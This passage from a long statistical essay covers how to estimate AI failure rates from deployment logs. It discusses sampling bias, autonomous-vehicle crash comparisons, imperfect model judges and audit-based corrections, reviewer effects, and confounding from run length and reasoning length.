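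The factor cancels only if the chance of keeping a success is the same for long and short requests. If reviewers save long successes twice as often, perhaps because they find them more interesting, the sample will contain 828 of them and the odds ratio will drop to 1.34. The chance of keeping a failure must not depend on length either.

The comparison group also determines what the analyst estimates. If the controls are a random tenth of all requests, successes and failures together, they will include about 500 long and 500 short requests. The same calculation then gives 860/360 = 2.39, which is the ratio of the two failure rates (17.2% and 7.2%) rather than the odds ratio. To calculate the rates themselves and the difference between them, the analyst also needs to know what fraction of requests the operator kept.

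A good sample of the log has the same biases as the log. The odds ratio of 2.68 includes the effect of difficulty, so an analyst has to compare tasks of similar difficulty. And if users have withheld the long, unfamiliar tasks, even a perfect sample will give an odds ratio of 0.44 for hard tasks, as though long inputs prevented failures.

### Crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, used a very different comparison group, matching each of 548 crashes of highly automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles by location, road type, day of the week and time of day. Both groups consist entirely of crashes, so the matched analysis includes no uneventful driving.

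The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79), 1.99 for turning and 0.34 for rain. Abdel-Aty and Ding present the first two as evidence that automated vehicles crash more often than human drivers in those conditions. But leaving the matching aside, their design estimates

(automated crashes at dawn or dusk / automated crashes at other times) ÷ (human crashes at dawn or dusk / human crashes at other times)

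This ratio compares the mix of crashes, so it can be high even for a safer fleet. Suppose automated vehicles drive at the same times as human drivers but crash 80% less often in full daylight or darkness and 50% less often at dawn or dusk. The ratio is then 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, even though they are safer at every hour. It would also rise if automated vehicles did more of their driving at dawn and dusk.

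The figure of 5.25 is doubtful even as a description of the mix. Abdel-Aty and Ding report in their supplement that 14 of the 548 automated crashes (2.55%) happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of the human crashes. Without matching, the odds ratio would be about 0.5. Matching can properly change an odds ratio, but the crashes were also matched on time of day, so most matched groups probably contained crashes in similar light. The result may therefore depend on the few groups where the light differed. The share of crashes that involved turning was also nearly equal before matching, at 10.8% for automated vehicles and 10.5% for human drivers.

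The supplement also gives crash rates by distance, but these don't make the comparison valid. It lists 0.05 crashes per million miles for human drivers in 2019, while its totals of 187,211 crashes and 351 billion miles give 0.53. The human totals come from a report on fatal and injury crashes, so they leave out minor collisions. Abdel-Aty and Ding call a direct comparison "not viable" because the two groups differ so much in numbers and in distance driven.

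*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) also uses only crash data, but its claims are limited to the mix of crash types. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was only 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. This seems to contradict the earlier result for turning, although Jang notes that the two studies define turning and select crashes differently.

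Jang's analysis also shows how a rule for including records can create a difference between automated and human crashes. One common rule counts a crash as serious if it caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a tow. Fleet operators often tow an automated vehicle because it cannot resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Under that rule, the share of reversing crashes was 10.3 times as large among automated crashes as among human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no automated reversing crashes remained in the data.

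Crash records can sometimes substitute for data on distance driven. Jang assumed that vehicles are rear-ended in proportion to how much they drive, and divided the number of times they rear-ended another vehicle by the number of times they were rear-ended. The ratio was 0.12 for driverless vehicles and 1.00 for human drivers. If automated vehicles brake abruptly and are hit more often as a result, the method exaggerates their advantage. Jang found no sign of this, but the crash data allow only an indirect check.

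Studies that use actual mileage can estimate crash rates. Jang, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Kusano and colleagues had earlier found 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. When they extended the work to 56.7 million miles and separated the types of crash, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. These cars are therefore unlikely to be generally worse than people at turning, though many intersection crashes involve no turning.

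In the insurance data, the choice of which human drivers to compare against changes the result only slightly. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers overall, and 86% fewer than drivers of new cars with modern safety aids.

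According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), two groups with equal mileage are comparable only if they also match in geography, road type and operating conditions, and count the same kinds of crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts contacts at less than 2 miles per hour, and cites a US government estimate that 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. If a fleet reported all of these crashes and equally safe human drivers reported only 40% of theirs, the fleet would appear to have two and a half times as many.

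## What if failures are easier to detect under some conditions than others?

Undetected failures distort comparisons within a deployment log, just as unreported collisions distort comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers. Because logs seldom contain a verified outcome, analysts rely on signs of failure, such as a low score from a model acting as judge, a thumbs-down, a repeated request, a complaint or a failed software test. If these signs reveal failures more reliably for short inputs than for long ones, long inputs will look safer than they are.

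### What the usual signs of failure miss

Model judges are cheap enough to run on every request, and Anthropic's success rates come from one. But a judge can only assess what the operator gives it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support agent. A judge that received only the request and the final reply appeared to catch 34% to 76% of four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. However, it had not detected any of these faults, because its input was identical to that from the faultless runs, which it flagged just as often.

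Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders in *Catching One in Five*. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic gate meant to stop bad conversations caught none. This was largely because the gate didn't use the judge's scores and responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and all 125 passed the gate. The judge was also better at catching errors visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language, than errors that spanned several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. The test conversations contained unusually many opportunities for multi-turn errors, so the gate might do better on real traffic.

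Users' reactions also miss some failures. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Cider Chat, a tool for programmers, whose users rated only 0.6% of turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The paper instead inferred satisfaction from follow-up prompts, which covered about 67% of conversations but none in which the user wrote only once. This method misses people who get a wrong answer and leave without replying. Counts of retries miss them too, and they include people who liked the first answer but wanted another version. People complain only about failures they notice, and software tests catch only the errors they were written to catch. Users may well miss more mistakes in a summary of a long contract than in a summary of an email, because they would have to read the contract to find them.

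### How unequal detection distorts a comparison

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a method flags. Specificity is the share of satisfactory outputs that it leaves unflagged. Together they determine the failure rate that an analyst observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 10% of requests fail whether the input is short or long, but the judge misses more of the failures on long inputs.

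| | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| Real failures flagged, as a share of all requests | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| False alarms, as a share of all requests | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| **Observed failure rate** | **10.8%** | **7.8%** |

Length has no effect here, but long inputs appear to lower the failure rate by 3 points. Collecting more data would make the analyst more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

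Detection errors do less harm when their rates are the same in both groups. The observed difference in failure rates is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, this factor is 0.88, so a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8.8 and a difference of zero stays at zero.

Unequal detection can also undo the benefit of adjusting for difficulty. If the judge in the table scored the running example's log of 10,000 requests, the crude estimate of length's effect would drop from 10 points to 3.6. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would remove the confounding, but the estimate would be about zero for easy tasks and would have the wrong sign for hard ones, at −4.8 points. The true effect is an increase of 2 points for both.

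There is some evidence that judges do worse on long material. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges chose between two agent runs. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 10.8 to 21.7 points less accurate at locating an agent's first error in the longest quarter of runs. Truncation is one possible cause. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports lower accuracy when a prompt exceeded the judge's context window (the most text it can process at once) and lost some of its content.

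These figures don't show the direction of the bias, because accuracy combines missed failures with false alarms. A judge that raised more false alarms on long inputs would make long inputs look more dangerous. But *AgentProcessBench* lists small errors hidden in long texts among those that models commonly overlook, so missed failures are the more likely problem.

A scorer with good overall accuracy can still distort a comparison. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to flag unsupported claims. The scorer had an F1 of 0.916 out of 1 (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct). Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. On 300 matched cases, the scorer flagged 9.3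 points more unsupported claims when a follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it was neutral. A separate reference model flagged only 2.3 points more, with a confidence interval that included zero. Crayton had no human labels, so the study shows that disagreement between the scorer and the reference model depended on the prompt, but not that the reference model was right.

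### Correcting the estimate with a random audit

An analyst can measure the judge's errors and correct for them in four steps:

1. Divide the requests by condition, and by difficulty as well if the analysis will adjust for it.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, including requests that the judge did not flag, and record each request's chance of selection.
3. Have people label the samples against the failure standard without showing them the judge's verdicts.
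4. Compare the labels with the verdicts in each group, and correct each group's failure rate before subtracting one from the other.

Samples of suspicious cases help find failures but give misleading error rates. When Crayton deliberately chose difficult cases, 66.7% of the scorer's flags on neutral prompts were correct, compared with 95.8% in a balanced sample.

The oldest correction, by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, solves the formula above for the true rate:

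true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected failure rate is (10.8 − 2)/88 = 10% for short inputs and (7.8 − 2)/58 = 10% for long ones, so the false benefit disappears. This works only because the correction uses each group's own sensitivity. If an analyst pooled the two audits and applied the average sensitivity of 75% to both groups, the correction would increase the false benefit from 3 percentage points to 4.1.

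Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it was 12.7 points behind according to the judge's raw verdicts. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference near zero, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The interval was so wide because the judge's verdicts on Gemma's right and wrong answers barely differed, which put the denominator in the correction formula close to zero and made the estimate very sensitive to small errors in the audit.

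Other recent applications show how much the correction depends on the audit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 pairs, then applied them to 65,704 pairs, assuming the error rates were the same throughout. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected each product catalogue separately, but one catalogue's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. The correction is also useless when a judge flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues point out about their ordering agent.

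Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels instead. The analyst takes the failure rate in the audit and uses the judge to allow for an unrepresentative draw:

estimate = human rate in audit + λ × (judge's rate in whole log − judge's rate in audit)

Suppose human reviewers find that 11% of the audited long requests failed. The judge flagged 9% of those requests but only 7.8% of all long requests, so the audit probably contains too many failures. With λ = 1, the estimate is 11 + (7.8 − 9) = 9.8%. A later version called PPI++ chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human rate.

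This makes PPI++ the safer choice for most logs. With 500 audited long requests from a very large log, and the error rates in the table, the standard error would be about 1.3 points from the human labels alone, 1.6 with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 1.0 with PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would thus be less precise than one that ignored the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered estimates more precise. With the older correction, however, an analyst can reuse error rates from another set of requests if the judge makes errors at the same rates there. PPI++ needs labels from the group in question. In Fiedler's biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

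An analyst who also wants to adjust for difficulty needs a corrected outcome for each request, which design-based supervised learning provides. The simplest version starts with the judge's verdict on each request, 1 for failure and 0 for success. For audited requests, the analyst subtracts the verdict from the human label, divides the difference by the request's chance of being audited, and adds the result to the verdict. If people audit one request in ten, a failure that the judge missed gets the value 0 + (1 − 0)/0.1 = 10, because it also represents missed failures among unaudited requests. A linear regression of these values on length and difficulty then gives an estimate without the judge's bias. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 text-classification tasks with labels from language models and found little bias.

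All three methods assume that the human labels are correct. When Zhang and colleagues had two people label the same 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. If people also miss more failures in long inputs, even a careful random audit will leave some of the bias.

### Why optional feedback cannot serve as the audit

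Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free human labels, but users decide which requests get them. Suppose again that 10% of requests fail, whether the input is short or long. Users click thumbs-down after 5% of failures on short inputs but only 3% of failures on long ones, because they notice fewer of the failures on long inputs. They click thumbs-up after 1% of successes. Then 36% of the ratings for short inputs are negative, compared with 25% for long ones. Both figures are far above the true 10%, and they differ even though the failure rates are the same.

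Statisticians call such labels missing not at random, because the chance of getting a label depends on the outcome itself. Weighting the ratings by topic or user does not solve the problem if unhappy users remain more likely to respond within each topic. The operator also can't work out the response rates from the click counts. In the example, 10,000 short requests would produce 50 thumbs-down and 90 thumbs-up. The counts would be the same if half of those requests failed and 1% of dissatisfied users and 1.8% of satisfied users clicked.

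Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this kind of selection on a public dataset with quality scores from GPT-4. The plain average of the ratings was off from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model with prior information about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond was off by 4 to 13 points, while versions without that information were off by 22 to 33. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators can get this information from the feedback channel itself. That seems optimistic, since very different response rates could produce the same click counts.

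Operators can reduce the problem by asking for feedback on every case. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 11 study participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations. Most operators could not expect ordinary users to give feedback that often.

Optional feedback can still help alongside a random audit. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that models fixed problems more often when they had the user's feedback, and that model judges often preferred the worse, unfixed answers. An analyst could therefore predict failure from both user ratings and a model judge's verdicts, then correct the predictions using human labels for a random sample.

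### When the human reviewers differ

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a working paper from October 2026, shows how much human scores can depend on the reviewer. Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches on nine aspects of the interview, such as delays and sound quality. Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored about half of each batch, and a third reviewer scored part of one batch. Because A and B scored interviews from the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could separate differences between reviewers from changes in the agent.

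The batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in overall scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Within the same batches, reviewer B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A. The gap was 1.40 for delays, where reviewers have to decide how long is too long, and close to zero for whether the video froze. Although B gave lower scores, B flagged fewer critical failures than A, so no single correction for strictness would have worked.

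B's arrival hid an improvement in the agent. The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but by 0.102 once the analysis adjusted for reviewers. A's scores alone rose by 0.124 a month, so the improvement doesn't depend on the statistical adjustment. For critical failures, the adjustment made the improvement smaller. The raw rate fell by 1.16 percentage points a month and the adjusted rate by 0.78, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

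Zhang and Esposito assume that reviewers got interviews of similar difficulty within each batch and that the reviewers' standards did not drift together. They also could not rule out that a change in the candidates explains part of the improvement. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This agrees with the adjusted scores, but candidates may also have become less inclined to complain.

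The same problem would arise in an audit of long and short inputs if a strict reviewer labelled most of the long ones. Assigning reviewers at random within each condition and giving some requests to two reviewers prevents this. Reviewers can also mistake a recording error for an agent failure. When a candidate lost the connection and rejoined, a bug could make a second recording overwrite the first, and Zhang and Esposito suspect that reviewers counted some of these cases as critical failures. An analyst who used those scores would overestimate how often dropped connections make the agent fail.

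Audits also go out of date. Most of the measured change in Zara's overall score came between logged releases, which complicates before-and-after comparisons around a release. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new scores, the firm could no longer have told whether the score had changed by as much as the largest change seen around a release. Because the estimate rests on only 14 batches, the plausible range is 1 to 21 weeks.

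## What goes wrong when the condition develops during the run?

The user sets the length of the input before the model starts to answer, but the number of messages, tool calls, retries and reasoning tokens depends on how the run goes. A run that is going badly usually gets longer, so an analyst can mistake a result of the trouble for its cause (reverse causation), even with accurate labels for failure and difficulty.

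Suppose an agent gets up to three attempts at each of 1,000 equally hard tasks. Each attempt has a 60% chance of success, and the agent stops attempting a task once it succeeds.

| Attempts in the run | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 240 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 160 | 64 | 40% |

Banning retries would raise the number of failures from 64 to 400. Retries still look harmful in the logs, because only the runs with the most attempts fail. Adjusting for task difficulty would not remove this bias, since the tasks are all equally hard. Follow-up prompts in a conversation pose the same problem.

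### Runs that end early

A condition that develops during a run, such as reaching 30 steps, can occur only if the run doesn't end first. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs crash within the first five steps. The agent later calls a search tool in a random half of the other 900. The tool has no effect, and 20% of the runs in each half fail. Runs with a search then fail 20% of the time (90 of 450), while runs without one fail 34.5% of the time (190 of 550), because the second group includes all the early crashes. The tool appears to prevent failures because only runs that got past the first steps had a chance to use it. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

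A step limit makes long runs look more prone to failure. If an operator stops unfinished runs at 100 steps and counts them as failures, the longest runs fail by definition. Early successes bias the estimate in the same direction, while early crashes make long runs look safer, so the direction of the bias depends on how runs end.

### Comparing runs of equal length

Comparing only runs with the same number of steps can avoid these problems, but it can also hide the effect of input length that the analyst wants to measure. In the running example, 4% of easy tasks with short inputs fail, as do 6% of those with long inputs. Suppose that, whatever the input length, 22% of runs with more than 20 steps fail and 2% of other runs fail. Suppose also that 10% of short-input runs and 20% of long-input runs take more than 20 steps. Long inputs then raise the failure rate only by making runs longer. A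 comparison within either group of runs would show no effect of input length, even though shortening the long inputs would prevent 2 failures in every 100 such requests.

The number of steps is a mediator here, and in a real log it would probably be a collider too, because hidden task difficulty also makes runs longer. Among runs that took more than 20 steps, those with short inputs probably had harder tasks than those with long inputs. Comparing these runs could make long inputs look protective, just as maternal smoking looks protective among underweight babies.

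### Why failed coding runs are longer

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on two collections of software issues, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the collection. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggested that stopping runs early could save computing power on "doomed attempts".

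The reported step counts show the risk of a simple step limit. On Lite, SWE-agent's longest failed run took 351 steps and its longest successful run took 537, so a limit between 351 and 537 steps would have stopped only successful runs. For another agent, Prometheus, a limit of 200 steps would have stopped only failed runs on Lite, but on Verified it would have stopped a successful run that took 546 steps. The comparison also mixed easy and hard tasks, so it could not show whether run length was related to failure after accounting for task difficulty.

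Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined this using 9,374 trajectories (step-by-step records of runs) from 19 agents that attempted the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent combined a language model with a framework, the software that gives the model tools and manages the run.

The first comparison pooled the tasks for each agent separately. Failed runs were longer than successful ones for every agent, by 14.0% for OpenHands with GPT-5 and by as much as 111.9% for SWE-agent with the model lm-32b. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, with correlations between −0.13 and −0.57. Harder tasks may therefore explain some of the extra length of failed runs.

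The second comparison kept the task fixed. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved and 29 that every agent solved, which left 416 that some agents solved and others did not. On these 416, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of them (63%), a split very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹).

Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, because task difficulty varies in the first and agent capability varies in the second, since the agents that solve a contested task tend to be the better ones. Among six agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined closely, the strong ones spent 35–37% of their steps checking their code and the weak ones 12–19%, regardless of the size of the required change. A strong agent may therefore take more steps and succeed more often without the extra steps causing its success.

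An invented example with two agents and two tasks reproduces both results even though length has no effect. Each agent attempts each task equally often and always takes the number of steps shown.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps, fails 10% | 60 steps, fails 50% |
| Weak agent | 20 steps, fails 40% | 40 steps, fails 90% |

The strong agent's failed runs average 55 steps and its successful runs 41. The weak agent's failed runs average 34 steps and its successful runs 23. Within each task, however, successful runs are longer than failed ones, averaging 26 steps versus 22 on the easy task and 57 versus 47 on the hard one.

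Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that length reflects both difficulty and capability. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the reversal as establishing that length reflects difficulty rather than the quality of an agent's strategy. This claim is too strong, because the second comparison removes one confounder but introduces another.

Repeated runs of one agent on one task would hold both the agent and the task fixed, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run for each pair. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used a benchmark on which 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times, and found 515 pairs of model and task with both successes and failures. Lee studied the choice of tools rather than run length, comparing each run's tools with those used in a majority of the successful runs by other model families. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap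 was 0.060 higher for successful runs than for failed ones. Lee treats this difference as causal because runs of the same model on the same task differ only through random sampling.

However, the same randomness affects whether the model misreads a file early on, which could lead both to unusual tool calls and to failure. The gap was close to zero for the first half of a run and widened mostly in the last quarter. Lee interprets this as gradual drift away from the usual tools, but the same pattern would appear if agents tried unusual tools after something had already gone wrong. Lee concedes that an unobserved difference between runs could explain the result, and proposes an experiment to steer some runs back towards the usual tools.

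### Reasoning length

Models usually produce longer reasoning on harder questions. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 answers to each question from four models. On competition mathematics, LN-Super-49B averaged 5,700 tokens on the third of questions that were easiest for it and 16,600 on the hardest third.

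Within a single question, shorter reasoning was usually more accurate. LN-Super-49B's shortest answer to each mathematics question was right 63.4% of the time, and its longest was right 28.9% of the time. But on the hardest third of a set of science questions, correct answers were as long as wrong ones or slightly longer for all four models.

These comparisons hold the model and the question fixed, but a model that has made a mistake may write more while trying to correct it. Wrong answers contained more words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of approach. LN-Super-49B used these words an average of 269 times in wrong answers to mathematics questions and 106 times in correct ones.

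Token limits make the relationship between answer length and accuracy harder to interpret. Hassid and colleagues excluded answers that were unfinished after 32,768 tokens, so their results describe only completed reasoning. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) limited two small models to about 8,000 tokens. On one mathematics benchmark, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. The average for wrong answers was so close to the limit that many of them had probably been cut off. When Su and colleagues ranked ten answers to each question by length, accuracy usually rose slightly and then fell as length increased, peaking somewhere from the shortest to the fourth-shortest answer.

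*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that answer length mattered mainly for questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Accuracy on these questions was highest near the average length of the correct answers, and lower for much shorter or longer ones. The arithmetic explains part of this result. Accuracy has little room to vary on questions that a model almost always gets right or wrong. The paper also measured each answer's length relative to the average for correct answers, so when a question has only a few correct answers, the calculation itself places them near the supposed optimum.

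### What happens when researchers set the length

Several studies have changed reasoning length directly, with results that depended on the method. One method makes a model keep reasoning by adding the word "wait" when it is about to stop. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, describe earlier work in which this improved accuracy at first but lowered it after many repetitions. In their own data from ten models, shorter reasoning was associated with higher accuracy on the same question. They then removed abandoned attempts from wrong chains of reasoning, and accuracy rose substantially. This suggests that failed attempts both lengthen the reasoning and mislead the model afterwards.

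*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) is the most careful test of length itself. Wang and Reid paired short and long answers in which a model followed the same plan for the same question, with the longer answer having at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Length and accuracy correlated at −0.252 in ordinary samples from one version of Qwen3-4B, but the association almost vanished in the matched pairs. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a mathematics benchmark.

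Wang and Reid then controlled the length by rewriting a chain of reasoning in a concise and a wordy version with the same facts and calculations. Models given the wordy version typically scored 1 to 4 points higher, though many of the individual differences could be due to chance. The benefit depended on who had written the prose, and meaningless filler of the same length didn't help. A rewritten chain also differs from what the model would have written itself, so the result may not apply exactly to ordinary use.

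Both tests estimate the effect of wordiness. A model with more room might also try a second plan or check its answer, and Wang and Reid excluded second plans by holding the plan fixed. In their paired answers, extra checking was associated with success for some models, while elaboration alone was not. An operator who sets a token budget changes wordiness, planning and checking together, so the near-zero effect of wordiness doesn't show that a smaller budget would be harmless.

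He et al. varied answer length by training models with an added reward for short or long answers. The reward for short answers shortened Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning at every difficulty level, and accuracy often improved on questions the model had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. But training changes more than length. Models rewarded for long answers began to repeat themselves, and when He et al. continued to reward Qwen3-4B for short answers, its answers eventually became longer again.

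*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) uses a more direct design, raising the step budget for attempts that failed and lowering it for attempts that succeeded. Choosing attempts by their outcome creates a new problem. If a model solves a task half the time, a second try will succeed after half of its failures even with the same budget. Measuring the budget's effect therefore requires either comparing the recovery rate with that of reruns at the original budget or assigning budgets at random.

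### Comparing runs from a fixed step

An analyst with only a log can avoid much of the trouble by comparing runs from a fixed step. Suppose the question is whether running the tests at step 10 prevents failure in a coding agent. The analyst takes every run still active at the start of step 10 and divides them by whether the agent runs the tests at that step. The analyst may adjust for the task, the model and anything the log shows about the first nine steps, such as errors and edits, but nothing later. The analyst then follows every run to its end.

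All the runs being compared have reached step 10, and later trouble cannot affect which group a run belongs to. If the agent first tests its code at step 14, the run stays in the group that had not tested by step 10, because moving it would use information from after that step. The result applies only to runs that reach step 10. The analyst can repeat the comparison at steps 20 and 30 to see whether the effect changes.

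The analyst should start following runs when the condition begins. For input length, which is present from the outset, that means the beginning of the run. Keeping only runs still active at step 10 would select them by whether they lasted that long, which input length may have affected.

The moment should also be a fixed number of steps, not a share of the run's final length. Lee compared runs at 10%, 25% and 50% of completion, points that nobody can identify until a run is over. Mehtiyev and Assunção avoided this by looking at the first ten steps, and found that agents that spent more of those steps editing code solved fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.78). Early editing is therefore a possible warning sign, but the correlation is across 19 agents, so it may only show that weaker agents start editing sooner.

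### When progress and conditions affect each other

A single fixed moment is not enough when an agent makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. Suppose an agent can search the documentation at step 5 and again at step 15. The first search helps it be on track at step 10, and an agent that is off track is more likely to search again. Progress at step 10 is then a mediator of the first search's effect and a confounder of the second's. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), which deals with medical prediction, calls this treatment-confounder feedback. It is part of the wider problem of time-varying confounding.

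In an invented log, the agent makes the first search in a random half of runs. At step 10, 60% of those runs are on track, compared with 40% of the rest. At step 15, the agent searches in 20% of the on-track runs and 80% of the off-track runs.

| Progress at step 10 | Failure rate without second search | Failure rate with second search |
|---|---|---|
| On track | 10% | 5% |
| Off track | 50% | 45% |

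The second search lowers the failure rate by 5 percentage points. The first lowers it by 8, because it puts an extra 20% of runs on track, where failure is 40 points less common. If the analyst ignores progress, the second search looks harmful, because runs with it fail 37% of the time and runs without it fail 18% of the time. Adjusting for progress gives the correct 5 points for the second search but makes the first appear to have no effect. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) makes the general point that ordinary adjustment and matching cannot fully handle such sequences.

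A marginal structural model solves the problem by weighting the runs instead of adjusting for progress. Each run's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the decision the agent made at step 15, given its progress. A run that was on track and had a second search counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, and one that was off track and had a second search counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. In the weighted log, progress no longer predicts the second search. A regression on the two searches alone then gives

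failure rate in % = 34 − 8 × (first search) − 5 × (second search)

where each search is 1 if it happened and 0 if not. *Score-Based Methods for Selecting Direct Causes in Reweighted Distributions* (2026) sets out a model of the same form for two medical treatments.

With more decisions, the analyst multiplies the weights together, and they can become enormous. Ten decisions that each had a probability of one half give a weight of 1,024. *DeepBlip* (2025) describes a stabilized version:

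weight = product over decisions of P(decision | earlier decisions) / P(decision | full history)

The numerator keeps the weights closer to 1. Analysts also often cut off the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, which makes the estimate steadier but leaves some confounding uncorrected.

Another method, the g-formula, predicts progress under each choice and then averages the failure rates. With both searches, it gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 45% = 21%, the same as the weighted regression.

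These methods rest on strong assumptions. *Proximal Causal Inference for Time Series from N-of-1 Mobile Device Data* (2026) lists several for marginal structural models, including a correct statistical model and no unmeasured confounding at any stage. For an agent's own decisions, a complete log comes closer to ruling out unmeasured confounding than a medical record does. The agent chooses its next action from the text in its context window, with some random sampling, so a log that keeps all of this text, including the reasoning, contains everything that influenced the choice. But hardly any two runs share the same text, so an analyst has to reduce it to a few measures, such as the number of errors so far, and these may miss what influenced the choice. Users' decisions are harder to adjust for, because someone may stop writing when they run out of time or find the answer elsewhere, and the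 log records neither.

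## How far can regression and weighting correct for difficulty?

Task difficulty can distort the estimated effect of even a condition that is present from the start, such as input length. If every request in the log has a correct difficulty label, the analyst can remove this distortion through standardization, which means calculating how often long and short requests would fail if both groups had the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

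In the running example, 55% of all requests are easy and 45% are hard. With that mix in both groups, the failure rates would be

short: 0.55 × 4% + 0.45 × 20% = 11.2%

long: 0.55 × 6% + 0.45 × 22% = 13.2%

The adjusted estimate is 2 points, which is the true effect. An analyst can choose a different mix of easy and hard tasks to suit the estimand. For a plan to shorten long inputs, the relevant mix is the one in the long requests (30% easy, 70% hard), which gives failure rates of 15.2% for short inputs and 17.2% for long ones. The difference is still 2 points only because length adds 2 points to the failure rate of both easy and hard tasks.

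### A difficulty label that is right 80% of the time

Logs rarely record true difficulty, so analysts use a difficulty proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Suppose the proxy in the running example is an easy-or-hard label that is right 80% of the time, regardless of the task's true difficulty, the input length or the outcome.

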